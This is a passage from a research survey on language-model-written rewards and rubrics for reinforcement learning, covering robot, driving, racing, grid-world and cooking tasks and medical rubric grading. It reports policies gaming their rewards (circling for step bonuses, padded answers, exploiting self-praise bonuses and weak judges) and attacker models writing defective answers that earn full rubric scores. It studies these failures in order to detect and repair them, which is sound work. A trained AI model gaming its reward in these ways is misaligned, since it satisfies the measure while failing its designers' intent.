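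Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with GPT-5, on 12 table-top tasks and four humanoid tasks. On the table-top tasks, Eureka and RDA both had much higher success rates than the human-written rewards, with RDA's success rate averaging 0.90. On the humanoid tasks, the human-written rewards mostly failed.

The choice of learner may have favoured the model-written rewards here. Each automated search chose among 20 or 40 candidate rewards by training them with the same learner that Lee and colleagues used for the final test, while the human rewards came unchanged from the benchmarks. A policy could also achieve a high success rate without doing everything the instructions asked. In the package task, for example, Eureka's humanoid threw the package to its destination instead of pushing it there.

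### A tuned human reward for driving

A published reward may be a weak baseline if nobody has tuned it for the learner being tested. In their driving experiment, Hazra and colleagues strengthened the human-written baseline by taking reward terms from the literature and running an exhaustive grid search for the weights that produced the best policy in their simulator. This removed much of the guesswork from the weights, but unlike GPT-4, the grid search could not add or reshape terms.

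New evaluators, who had not taken part in the search, then compared pairs of videos of the best policies. Their choices set each driver's Elo rating, starting from 1500:

| Driver | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 |
| REvolve, human feedback | 1575 |
| REvolve, automatic feedback | 1529 |
| Eureka, human feedback | 1499 |
| Eureka, automatic feedback | 1411 |
| Expert reward with tuned weights | 1397 |

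In an Elo system, a driver with a lead of $d$ points should win a fraction $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ of comparisons. REvolve's 178-point lead over the well-tuned expert reward therefore corresponds to winning about 74% of the time. Eureka with automatic feedback, the version closest to the original Eureka, leads the expert reward by only 14 points, which corresponds to winning 52% of the time. Most of the improvement came from the evolutionary search and human feedback.

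That feedback consisted of about 1,400 comparisons over seven generations. A model wrote the code for REvolve's best reward, but the code reflects a great deal of human judgement about driving.

Hazra and colleagues also used the same rewards to train new policies in two unfamiliar settings. In a new landscape with similar traffic, REvolve's policy lasted an average of 1,146 of 1,500 steps, compared with 759 for Eureka and 710 for the expert reward. In heavier traffic, all three failed early, at 135, 99 and 71 of 1,000 steps, while the human driver completed every episode. REvolve still scored 0.68 on the hand-written task metric in heavy traffic and the human driver 0.75, a small gap given how much longer the human lasted. The three rewards ranked the same in both settings, though again with only two random seeds.

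### Racing against GT Sophy

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tried to beat a stronger human-written reward, which reinforcement learning experts and game designers had refined over a long period. It was the reward for GT Sophy, a program that races better than top human players in the Gran Turismo video game.

GPT-4o received only a description of the available variables and a request for an agent that would "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules" and show good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, it wrote ten reward functions, and a filter selected five for training. GPT-4.1 then compared the five trained agents in pairs, using video and driving data, and one of the researchers wrote comments on the winner for the next round. The search did not use a task metric.

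The researchers ran ten such searches and did a full-length training run with the final reward from each. Every driver then started last in four-lap races against 19 of the game's built-in opponents. If a driver spent more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five Sophy agents, the researchers counted it as finishing last. This rule favours Sophy, because its own agents meet the limit by definition.

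| Result, out of ten searches | Full system | One reward per round | No human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed within the limits | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Better average finish than Sophy | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The best model-written reward produced a driver that finished an average of 243 metres behind the leader, compared with 318 metres for Sophy. This is impressive given such a vague request, but it was the best of ten searches. The other seven searches with the full system did not beat the expert reward, although each trained 20 candidates.

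The human comments mattered most for getting the drivers to follow the rules. When a language model wrote the feedback instead, seven of the ten drivers broke the limits. Poor judgment by GPT-4.1 was probably not the cause, because in a separate test it agreed with people's choices between two drivers 74% of the time, while people agreed with one another 79% of the time. But a pairwise choice shows only which of two drivers is better, and both may drive too aggressively.

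When Ma, Subramanian and colleagues changed only the weights in the generated rewards to match the best one as closely as possible, the average correlation with it rose to nearly 1. The searches had therefore mostly found the same terms but weighted them differently. Choosing weights is thus a weak point for language models as well as for people. Similarity to Sophy's reward hardly predicted how well a generated reward worked (correlation −0.18 with finishing position).

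### All three sources on 13 tasks

Wang and colleagues compared hard-coded, hand-engineered and model-written rewards using the same learning algorithm. Nine of their 13 environments are small grid worlds from the MiniGrid collection. In DoorKey, for example, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only nearby cells. In two other environments, an arm reaches for a target, and in the last two, a simulated body runs or hops.

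In the one-shot condition, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a single reward from a short description of the task. In the refined condition, the system trained a policy on the reward for 500 episodes (200 for the simulated arms and bodies), sent the results back to the model with warnings about likely faults, and let it revise its code up to three times. A person wrote the hand-crafted rewards, which included tuned bonuses. Wang and colleagues generally trained ten policies per condition, with a newly generated reward for each policy in the model-written conditions.

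The table gives average success rates over the last 100 training episodes, in percent. The last two rows are the reaching tasks.

| Environment | Success check only | Hand-crafted | One-shot | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 63.1 | 38.2 | 54.4 |
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 85.3 | 99.7 |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 100.0 | 58.3 | 97.6 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 18.9 | 15.8 | 24.3 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 29.2 | 31.2 | 86.7 |
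| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 23.3 |
| MultiRoom-N6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5 | 6.5 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Reacher | 65.0 | 75.4 | 77.0 | 73.7 |
| FetchReach | 6.5 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 12.8 |

The two DoorKey rows show that guidance helps when an agent rarely finds the goal by chance. In the 5×5 grid, an agent finds it often enough to learn from the success check alone, and the one-shot rewards only made results worse. In the 8×8 grid, an agent almost never finds the goal by chance, so it learns almost nothing from the success check, while the hand-crafted reward worked in all ten runs.

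The success check had the highest average of the four rewards on LavaGap and FourRooms. Its lead over the hand-crafted reward on LavaGap was well within the noise, but the one-shot rewards did much worse. When an agent can already find the goal, extra reward terms probably do less to guide it than to give it ways to earn reward without reaching the goal.

Model-written rewards had their largest advantage on KeyCorridor, at 86.7% against 29.2% for the hand-crafted reward. The hand-crafted reward was one person's attempt, so the gap can't show how well people in general would do. The refined result was also hard to reproduce.

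Success on the hardest tasks, BlockedUnlockPickup and MultiRoom, stayed below 1% with all of the rewards. The running and hopping environments already come with dense rewards, and neither kind of model-written reward was clearly better than those.

### How the one-shot rewards failed

Wang and colleagues read the generated code and found two common faults. They call the first *reward flooding*, in which small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. In DoorKey-8×8, one reward function gave 0.02 for each step forward, so fifty steps earned 1, as much as a typical reward for success. The agent learned to walk in circles to collect these small rewards, and it succeeded in only about 5% of episodes.

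The second fault is misunderstanding the environment's code. In MiniGrid, action 0 turns the agent left and action 2 moves it forward, but the model sometimes treated the numbers as directions on the map. It also used variables that did not exist. After Wang and colleagues put a complete description of the interface in the prompt, these errors no longer appeared in the rewards they tested, so the errors were due more to the prompt than to the model's ability.

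A third fault, bonuses too small to guide learning, was rare and hard to tell apart from a failure of the learning algorithm.

One published sequence of revisions fixed a case of flooding. The first reward function for DoorKey-8×8 gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for each step spent holding the key, so holding the key for 25 steps gave as much reward as opening the door. The trial policy succeeded 29% of the time. The model then removed the reward for holding the key and rewarded progress across the grid, which raised success to 67%. Larger bonuses and more rewards for exploration raised it to 78%.

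In the final version, the model also removed the continuing rewards for exploration. The code tracked progress only to decide when to penalise an agent that had stopped moving. After full training, the policy succeeded 99% of the time. An engineer who had watched the agent might have made much the same changes.

The system finds faults with simple rules. If the average reward in the trial run is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, it warns the model about possible reward hacking. If both numbers are below 0.1, it warns that the guidance may be too weak. (A third rule, for learning that has stalled, never applied in the main grid tests because the trial runs were too short.)

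These rules can hurt results on tasks they do not fit. The running and hopping environments have no success flag, so the recorded success rate was always zero, even when the average reward was around 2,000. The system therefore warned about reward hacking in every round, and the model kept removing useful reward terms. On the hopping task, training with the model's refined rewards reached an average return of 525, compared with 882 for the environment's own reward with the same total amount of training.

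Replacing the rule with one that follows the trend in returns stopped the false warnings but did not clearly improve the results. The hopping agent mainly needed more training rather than a different reward.

### What refinement adds

The rise from 58.3% to 97.6% on DoorKey-8×8 looks like the effect of learning from a trial run. But the prompts differed too. The refined condition also included a list of common mistakes, which the one-shot condition did not have. Wang and colleagues separated these effects by removing parts of the feedback:

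| Feedback before each revision | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Results and a fixed list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Results, the list and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Asking for another attempt with only the numbers barely helped on KeyCorridor. The fixed list seems to account for much of the improvement, and an engineer can include it in the first prompt with no extra effort. The specific warnings may help further, but ten runs were too few to tell.

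They then gave the one-shot condition the same list and a complete description of the interface. They also tested two stronger models, and each pair of runs started from the same reward:

| Model | Task | One-shot | Refined | Difference (95% interval), points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% | +15.4 (−5.5 to 43.8) |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −5.6 (−40.3 to 30.5) |
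| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% | +8.8 (−0.3 to 26.7) |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | +15.7 (3.7 to 29.4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% | +0.1 (−0.8 to 1.3) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | +15.2 (−25.1 to 51.9) |

None of the six differences is statistically significant after correcting for six comparisons. This weakens the claim that refinement generally helps, but it doesn't show that refinement is useless. For Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, four runs improved and the other six did not change. Chance alone would make all four changes go in the same direction 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%, of the time. With so few changed runs, the result could not have reached the usual 5% threshold even before the correction. Refinement probably helps when the first reward is bad, which better prompts and models make less common.

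The headline result for KeyCorridor, 86.7% success over ten runs, is even less certain. In their other tests, Wang and colleagues repeated the default procedure with Haiku on this task five times, using three to five runs each time, and success averaged 71%, 55%, 53%, 40% and 35%. These repeats are small and vary a lot, but all five averages are below 86.7%, so the original ten runs were probably lucky.

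Other ways of using the same training budget also did well. In one, Wang and colleagues had Haiku write two reward functions, kept the better one, had the model revise it twice using only the results, and trained on the best of the four. This reached 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor. Refinement with specific warnings did worse on average (94.6% and 46.5%), but the differences were not significant.

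In a student project at Stanford, refinement fixed a simpler fault. GPT-4o's first reward function for sliding an object to a target gave a higher reward for getting closer but no bonus for success, so a near miss scored almost as much as reaching the target. Refinement raised the correlation between reward and success from 0.28 to 0.87, and the success rate from 14% to 64%. High correlation was not enough by itself, since two other reward functions in the project, for picking up an object, had correlations above 0.95 but success rates below 5%.

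### A stronger model in a shared kitchen

The studies so far mostly use older or smaller models. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) used GPT-6.1 Sol to write rewards for pairs of cooperating agents. Two of their three tasks come from Overcooked, a cooking simulator. In the Forced Coordination layout, a counter separates two chefs, and one has to pass ingredients and dishes to the other. A delivered soup earns 20 points only if it contains three onions. In the third task, two agents have to collect food together.

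Urgun and Gungor compared a success check and a hand-written reward with three ways of using the model. The first follows Eureka's loop. In the second, the model works as an agent that can read the simulator's code, analyse earlier results and run short training trials. The third adds measurements of which actions a reward favours and how it divides credit between the two agents. Each search had a budget of six full training runs per task. They then froze the chosen rewards and trained five new policies on each.

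| Reward | Forced Coordination | Asymmetric Advantages | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success check only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.70 |
| Hand-written | 65.6 | 194.8 | 0.66 |
| Model, Eureka's loop | 65.1 | 345.3 | 0.74 |
| Model as agent | 37.3 | 372.1 | 0.75 |
| Model as agent, with measurements | 87.2 | 380.4 | 0.88 |

Agents again learned nothing from the success check when success needed a long sequence of steps, but they did about as well with it as with the hand-written reward when success was easier to find. In the second kitchen, Asymmetric Advantages, all three model-written rewards were far better than the hand-written one. In Forced Coordination, however, Eureka's loop started from the hand-written reward and ended with one that was no better.

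The best model-written reward in Forced Coordination earned about one more soup per episode than the hand-written reward. With only five policies per reward, the 95% interval for this advantage runs from −8.8 to 50.3 points. Each method also had only one search per task, so another search might have found a better or worse reward.

Forced Coordination also shows how much the choice of human reward can affect such a comparison. The simulator's built-in shaped reward gives each bonus only to the chef who performs the action. It also includes a bonus of 5 for picking up any cooked soup, even a worthless one. Policies trained with this reward delivered 407 soups in 150 test episodes. All were invalid, and most contained a single onion.

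The hand-written reward in the table has the same terms and weights as the simulator's own reward, but it divides the bonuses equally between the chefs. This change raised the average score from 0.4 to 65.6, because the chef who passes the ingredients now shares the bonus for using them. The best model-written reward scored about a third higher than the hand-written one but more than 200 times higher than the simulator's own, so its apparent advantage depends heavily on the baseline.

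The model's searches started from human-written rewards. In Forced Coordination, both agent versions started from the simulator's faulty reward, which partly explains why the version without measurements did so badly there.

### How far to rely on one generated reward

A generated reward can fail because the code is bad or because a particular training run goes badly. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues took five generated rewards for each of four tasks and trained a policy on each reward with the same five random seeds. They then estimated how much of the variation in results came from each source:

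| Task | Reward code | Training seed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| KeyCorridor | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Reacher | 19% | 23% | 57% |
| Hopper | 7% | 30% | 63% |

The remainder includes cases where a reward works with some seeds but not others. With 25 runs per task, most of these estimates are very rough, but for DoorKey-8×8 the interval for the reward code's share is 66% to 100%. On that task, retraining with the same bad reward is unlikely to help, but generating a new one may. For the reaching and hopping tasks, a poor result is weaker evidence that the reward is bad.

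The ten one-shot rewards for DoorKey-8×8 had an average success rate of 58.3%, with a standard deviation of 47.3 points. This is close to the largest standard deviation that ten results with this average could have, which suggests that about six of the rewards taught the task well and the other four hardly taught it at all.

Wang and colleagues generated three rewards, gave each a short trial run and fully trained a policy on the best. The success rate was 92.3%. If each reward independently has a 58.3% chance of working, the chance that at least one of three works is almost the same, at 1 − 0.417³, or 92.7%. Choosing the best reward this way only works if the engineer can measure success separately from the generated rewards. Otherwise, a reward for walking in circles might look best.

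Better models and prompts make a generated reward more likely to work, but a single reward is still not safe to use unchecked. With the complete prompt, Opus 5's one-shot rewards averaged 91.1% on DoorKey-8×8, with a standard deviation of 28.1 points. Nine perfect results and one of 11% would give these numbers, so about one reward in ten probably still failed. DeepSeek's rewards were almost perfect on DoorKey-8×8 but averaged 62.7% on KeyCorridor.

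If an untrained agent sometimes completes a task by chance, the success check is the best reward to start with, because shaping often gained little and sometimes did harm. When success is too rare to learn from but the steps towards it are clear, a careful hand-crafted reward can be very reliable, as it was on DoorKey-8×8. Model-written rewards have the strongest results when a search can try many candidates and a trustworthy metric or human judge can choose between them. They are also useful when nobody knows good weights in advance, though the Gran Turismo searches often failed to find weights that beat the experts'.

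Having a model write extra candidate rewards is cheap. Wang and colleagues estimate that all 466 requests to the three models in their matched comparison cost $9.49, or about two cents each. Most of the cost of a second or third reward comes from the training needed to find out whether it works.

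## Model-written rubrics for tasks that no program can check

A program can check a sum by comparing it with the right answer, and a bug fix by running the code. It cannot check medical advice in either way. Two good answers to a question about chest pain may hardly share a sentence, and an accurate answer can still be bad if it leaves out the symptom that needs an ambulance. To train a model on such questions, designers use a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for one question, written by an expert or a language model. During training, a *judge model* reads each answer and marks every criterion as met or unmet. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

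### From criteria to a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 otherwise. Criteria with positive weights describe what the answer should contain, and those with negative weights describe what it should avoid. The reward lies between 0 and 1, and a partly good answer receives partial reward.

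The next example uses four of the seven criteria in a rubric that GPT-4o wrote for *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The task is to work out how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives a total of 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because rapid overcorrection is harmful.

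Suppose answer A states only the right dose. Answer B calculates 780 mEq, recommends giving all of it and warns that rapid correction is risky.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the formula to work out the total | 5 | Unmet | Met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | 5 | Met | Unmet |
| Explains why the first dose is only part of the total | 4 | Unmet | Unmet |
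| Gives the full amount without mentioning the risks | −1 | Unmet | Unmet |

Both answers score (5 + 1)/15 = 0.40, although B recommends about five times the right dose. The rubric's other three criteria mostly reward details of the calculation and the patient's data, so B could score higher than the other answer when all seven criteria are counted.

Now suppose the judge mistakes B's remark about risks for an explanation of why the first dose should be partial, and marks the third criterion as met. B's reward rises to 10/15 = 0.67, and training favours the overdose. A better judge would correct this mistake but would not break the tie at 0.40, because the tie comes from the criteria and their weights, which the judge had applied correctly.

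In their training runs, Gunjal and colleagues got their best results overall by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating out of ten. This method avoids choosing numerical weights, but it hides how much each criterion contributed to the rating.

### What a weak judge teaches

Mahmoud and colleagues designed their study to measure the judge's errors separately from the rubric's. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using model-written rubrics from a public collection. For each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the same answers against the same rubrics. The strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on about 92% of criteria, and the weak one agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

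Every 25 training steps, they calculated the weighted share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards. Some rejected marks would appear even without any learning, since a judge that errs at random also changes its marks from one checkpoint to the next. The rise in the share is therefore better evidence of exploitation than its level at any one checkpoint.

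The medical policy trained with the weak judge also got worse on an outside benchmark, HealthBench, which has 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics that physicians wrote. Its score peaked at 0.293 at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of what it had gained. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training, when it scored 0.316.

A language model sorted all 53,447 rejected marks by the kind of mistake, and three kinds accounted for about a third each:

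- The criterion requires several things, and the judge accepts an answer with only some of them (36%).
- The judge reads something into the answer that it never states, as with B's explanation above (35%).
- The judge accepts a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim (29%).

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both. Splitting compound criteria in the rubric would presumably prevent some mistakes of the first kind.

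As with the faulty arithmetic checkers, a policy can learn to trigger such mistakes. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They deliberately biased the reward by adding a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words or praise for itself, and trained Qwen3-4B on the total. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. On HealthBench, training without a bonus raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

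The policy took much longer to find some biases than others. On a set of instruction-following tasks, it began exploiting the bonus for certain words at about step 116 and the bonus for self-praise at about step 478. A judge can therefore look safe in a short training run but be exploited in a longer one.

### What the rubric leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge to answers from the model they had started from. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not.

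The ratings for separate qualities, on a seven-point scale, suggest why:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The trained policy wrote much longer answers with more factual claims, including more false ones. In a sample of 500 rubrics, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that an answer meets by containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to criteria that require the judge to verify a claim or confirm that something is absent. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% in the second. The formula above allows penalties, but every weight in these rubrics was positive.

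This imbalance is hard to avoid because it is much easier to list the facts a good answer needs than all the ways an answer might mislead. Physicians do somewhat better, but their rubrics for HealthBench still put 76.1% of the weight on things an answer should contain.

A stronger judge helped somewhat. In medicine, overall quality fell less than half as much with the strong judge as with the weak one, and in science it fell about a fifth as much. But even in science, the panel without a rubric preferred the trained policy on only 37.6% of questions. Even a strong judge can't penalise a failure that no criterion mentions.

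One weakness of this evidence is that the judges without a rubric are also language models, which may rate long answers lower than patients would. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each configuration only once and did not test whether adding penalties to the rubrics would have prevented the decline.

### Attacking a rubric before training

A rubric can also reward the wrong thing. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had language models write rubrics for questions that the supplied documents could not answer. One question demanded a single percentage for the chance that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents reported no prevention trials. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a criterion that gave full marks for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials proved a lack of effect. An answer with that figure scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the documents gave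 no such probability scored 36.

Qin and colleagues gave each rubric to an attacking model and asked it for a high-scoring answer. The attacker produced an invalid answer that scored at least as well as the honest one on 8% to 26% of 150 questions, depending on which of eleven models had written the rubric. These rates depend heavily on how the experimenters detect invalid answers. For one model's rubrics on a harder set of 45 questions, changing only the final check raised the rate from 33% to 76%. The attacker could read the rubric, whereas a policy in training has to find such answers by trial and error.

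Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, use attacks like these to repair rubrics before training starts. They give two examples of defective answers that earn full reward under rubrics a model wrote directly from the question. One answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and the rubric checks only the name. In the other example, the rubric requires a definition of convergence without specifying what it must include, so a wrong definition passes.

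Their system, RubricArmor, repeats the following steps up to seven times:

1. An attacking model writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. The judge confirms that the answer earns full reward, and a separate model confirms that the defect is real.
3. A repair model revises the rubric.
4. The system keeps the revision if the bad answer now loses reward and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria have survived.

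Yang and colleagues measured the gain on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, counting how often the better answer earned the higher reward (a tie counted as half). Averaged over nine test sets, directly written rubrics got 70.1% of pairs right, revised ones 77.1%, and the best competing method 74.0%. On one group of tests, the rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

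Writing out an actual bad answer was important. When the attacker only described possible defects, accuracy was 71.7%, barely above the starting point. When it wrote answers that satisfied the rubric but didn't try to make them bad, accuracy was 72.8%.

Yang and colleagues also trained three small models with rubrics for 2,000 user queries. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a general test of answer quality, after an adjustment that removes the advantage of longer answers:

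| Policy | Before training | Directly written rubrics | Revised rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6% | 18.2% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 30.2% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 42.4% |

Directly written rubrics had gaps but still improved all three policies, so a rubric that an attacker can defeat may still be useful for training. The revised rubrics were better, but only slightly for the strongest policy. Less gaming is a plausible explanation for the gains, but it is unconfirmed because Yang and colleagues did not check whether the policies had learned to give answers like the one about Paris.

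### Whether a cheap judge is good enough

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, seem to reach a more reassuring conclusion. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on HealthBench, and the largest also on legal and financial questions from PRBench, a similar benchmark. Twelve models served as training judges, though not in every setting. Three expensive models then scored the finished policies.

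The table shows some of the results on HealthBench's hard questions. Agreement is the F1 score, which is 1 when the training judge and the expensive models mark the same criteria as met.

| Training judge | Agreement | Score, 8B policy | Score, 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
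| Mistral 4 small | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Agreement with the expensive models is a poor guide to the policy's final score here, just as accuracy on labelled answers was a poor guide for the mathematics checkers. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agree with the expensive models equally well, but one more than doubled the larger policy's score and the other halved it. The cause of the drop is unknown.

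Very poor judges caused harm. With LFM2 24B as the judge, the smallest policy's answers shrank from about 800 tokens (short fragments of text) to about one.

"Cheap" in the title refers to price, and cheap judges can be accurate. Gemma 4 31B was the most accurate of the twelve on these questions and cost $0.77 per 1,000 graded answers, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6. Across all the benchmarks, Gemma 4 26B came within about one point of the best training judge on average. None of the three most expensive models served as a training judge, so nobody knows how much better a policy they would have produced.

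The three studies mostly measure different errors:

| | Mahmoud and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Plesner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they varied | Judge | Rubric | Judge |
| Who wrote the rubrics | Models | Models | Experts |
| How they scored the policies | With the rubrics and without | General benchmarks | With rubrics from the same benchmarks |
| Could it expose a missing criterion? | Yes | Indirectly | No |

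Plesner and colleagues used each benchmark's own rubrics for both training and scoring. If those rubrics fail to penalise padding, a policy that pads its answers does well on both. This may have happened on PRBench, where average answers grew from about 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, just below the 5,000-token limit. The extra text may be useful detail or filler, and the scores don't show which. Their finding that training tolerates an imperfect judge is therefore compatible with the finding that a good judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric.

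The studies by Plesner and by Mahmoud both cover judge errors, and they disagree less about them than it seems. Training with Mahmoud's weak judge also improved the policy at first, and the policy's best HealthBench score was only 2.3 points below the best score with the strong judge. The decline came after step 200. Plesner's HealthBench runs stopped after about 100 steps and 12,000 prompts, counting repeats, while Mahmoud's medical runs went through about 63,000. Plesner and colleagues may have stopped before their policies learned to exploit the judge much, and they say they ran no dedicated test for such exploitation. Their result supports using an inexpensive judge for a short run, but it is weak evidence about long ones.

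### Expert-written and model-written rubrics

In the most direct comparison, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with different rewards on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts. They then used the physicians' rubrics to score its answers to 1,000 other prompts.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
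| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

o3-mini, which wrote the last set of rubrics, did as well as the physicians when it had a good reference answer to work from. The 1.1-point difference is too small to show that either was better. If anything, the test favored the physicians' rubrics, because it used rubrics of the same kind. Without a reference answer, model-written rubrics did about three points worse than the physicians'. But in a related test, rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without references reached 34.2%, so part of that gap may depend on which model writes the rubrics.

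In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers and had experts write a rubric for each question without seeing the answers. Seven judge models then chose the better answer in each pair, once with their own rubric and once with the experts'. Gemini 3 Pro chose correctly 60.4% of the time with its own rubrics and 82.5% with the experts', and DeepSeek-v3.2 went from 57.8% to 84.9%. The gap was between 22 and 28 points for all seven models. Writing more rubrics or refining them did not close it.

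One of their questions is what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year", with no interest rate given. The experts' rubric requires the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so an answer that assumes a 3% rate passes and one that asks for the rate fails. The five rubric-writing methods that Zhang and colleagues analysed recovered only 26% to 54% of the experts' criteria.

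Differences between the two comparisons probably explain most of the discrepancy. Zhang and colleagues selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer looks better because it is longer or more polished. They also measured single choices and did not train a policy. A small policy can learn a lot from even a rough rubric, and errors on individual questions may partly cancel over thousands of prompts. Missing criteria probably harm training too, since Mahmoud's medical policy gave more complete but less accurate answers after training, even with the strong judge.

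Other studies add little direct evidence. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares four sources of rubrics for training one model: GPT-5, Gemini, the model itself and the benchmarks. No source was best on every test, but it is unclear whether experts wrote the benchmarks' rubrics. *RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety training for agents, compares model-written rubrics with a version revised by people. The revised rubrics were generally stricter, mainly because people had tightened criteria that were too lenient or too vague. Having an expert revise a model's draft may therefore catch some of these faults at less cost than having the expert write every rubric from scratch.

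## Behaviour that scores well and misses the intention

Every reward described so far stands in for something its designer wanted but could not write down completely. Policies have passed unit tests without solving the task, given wrong answers that earned full marks under rubrics, and walked in circles to collect step bonuses in reward code written by a language model. This has happened with rewards written by people and by models, so switching from one to the other does not remove the problem.

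Two older cases show how different the causes can be. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent in the boat-racing game Coast Runners that received a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the course. It went round in circles hitting the same blocks and never finished the race. This is the same fault as a bonus for each grasp, and a designer could find it by examining the reward function before training. In the other case, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The mistake was an assumption about the simulator's physics. Krakovna and colleagues point out that such assumptions are usually details that never occurred to the designer, which makes them hard to look for.

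### When a proxy can be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether any simplified reward is safe to optimise. They call the reward used in training the *proxy* and the reward that expresses what the designer wants the *true reward*. Let $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under each. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

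$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

Changing from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*. It may give equal returns to two policies whose true returns differ, but it never ranks two policies in the opposite order from the true reward.

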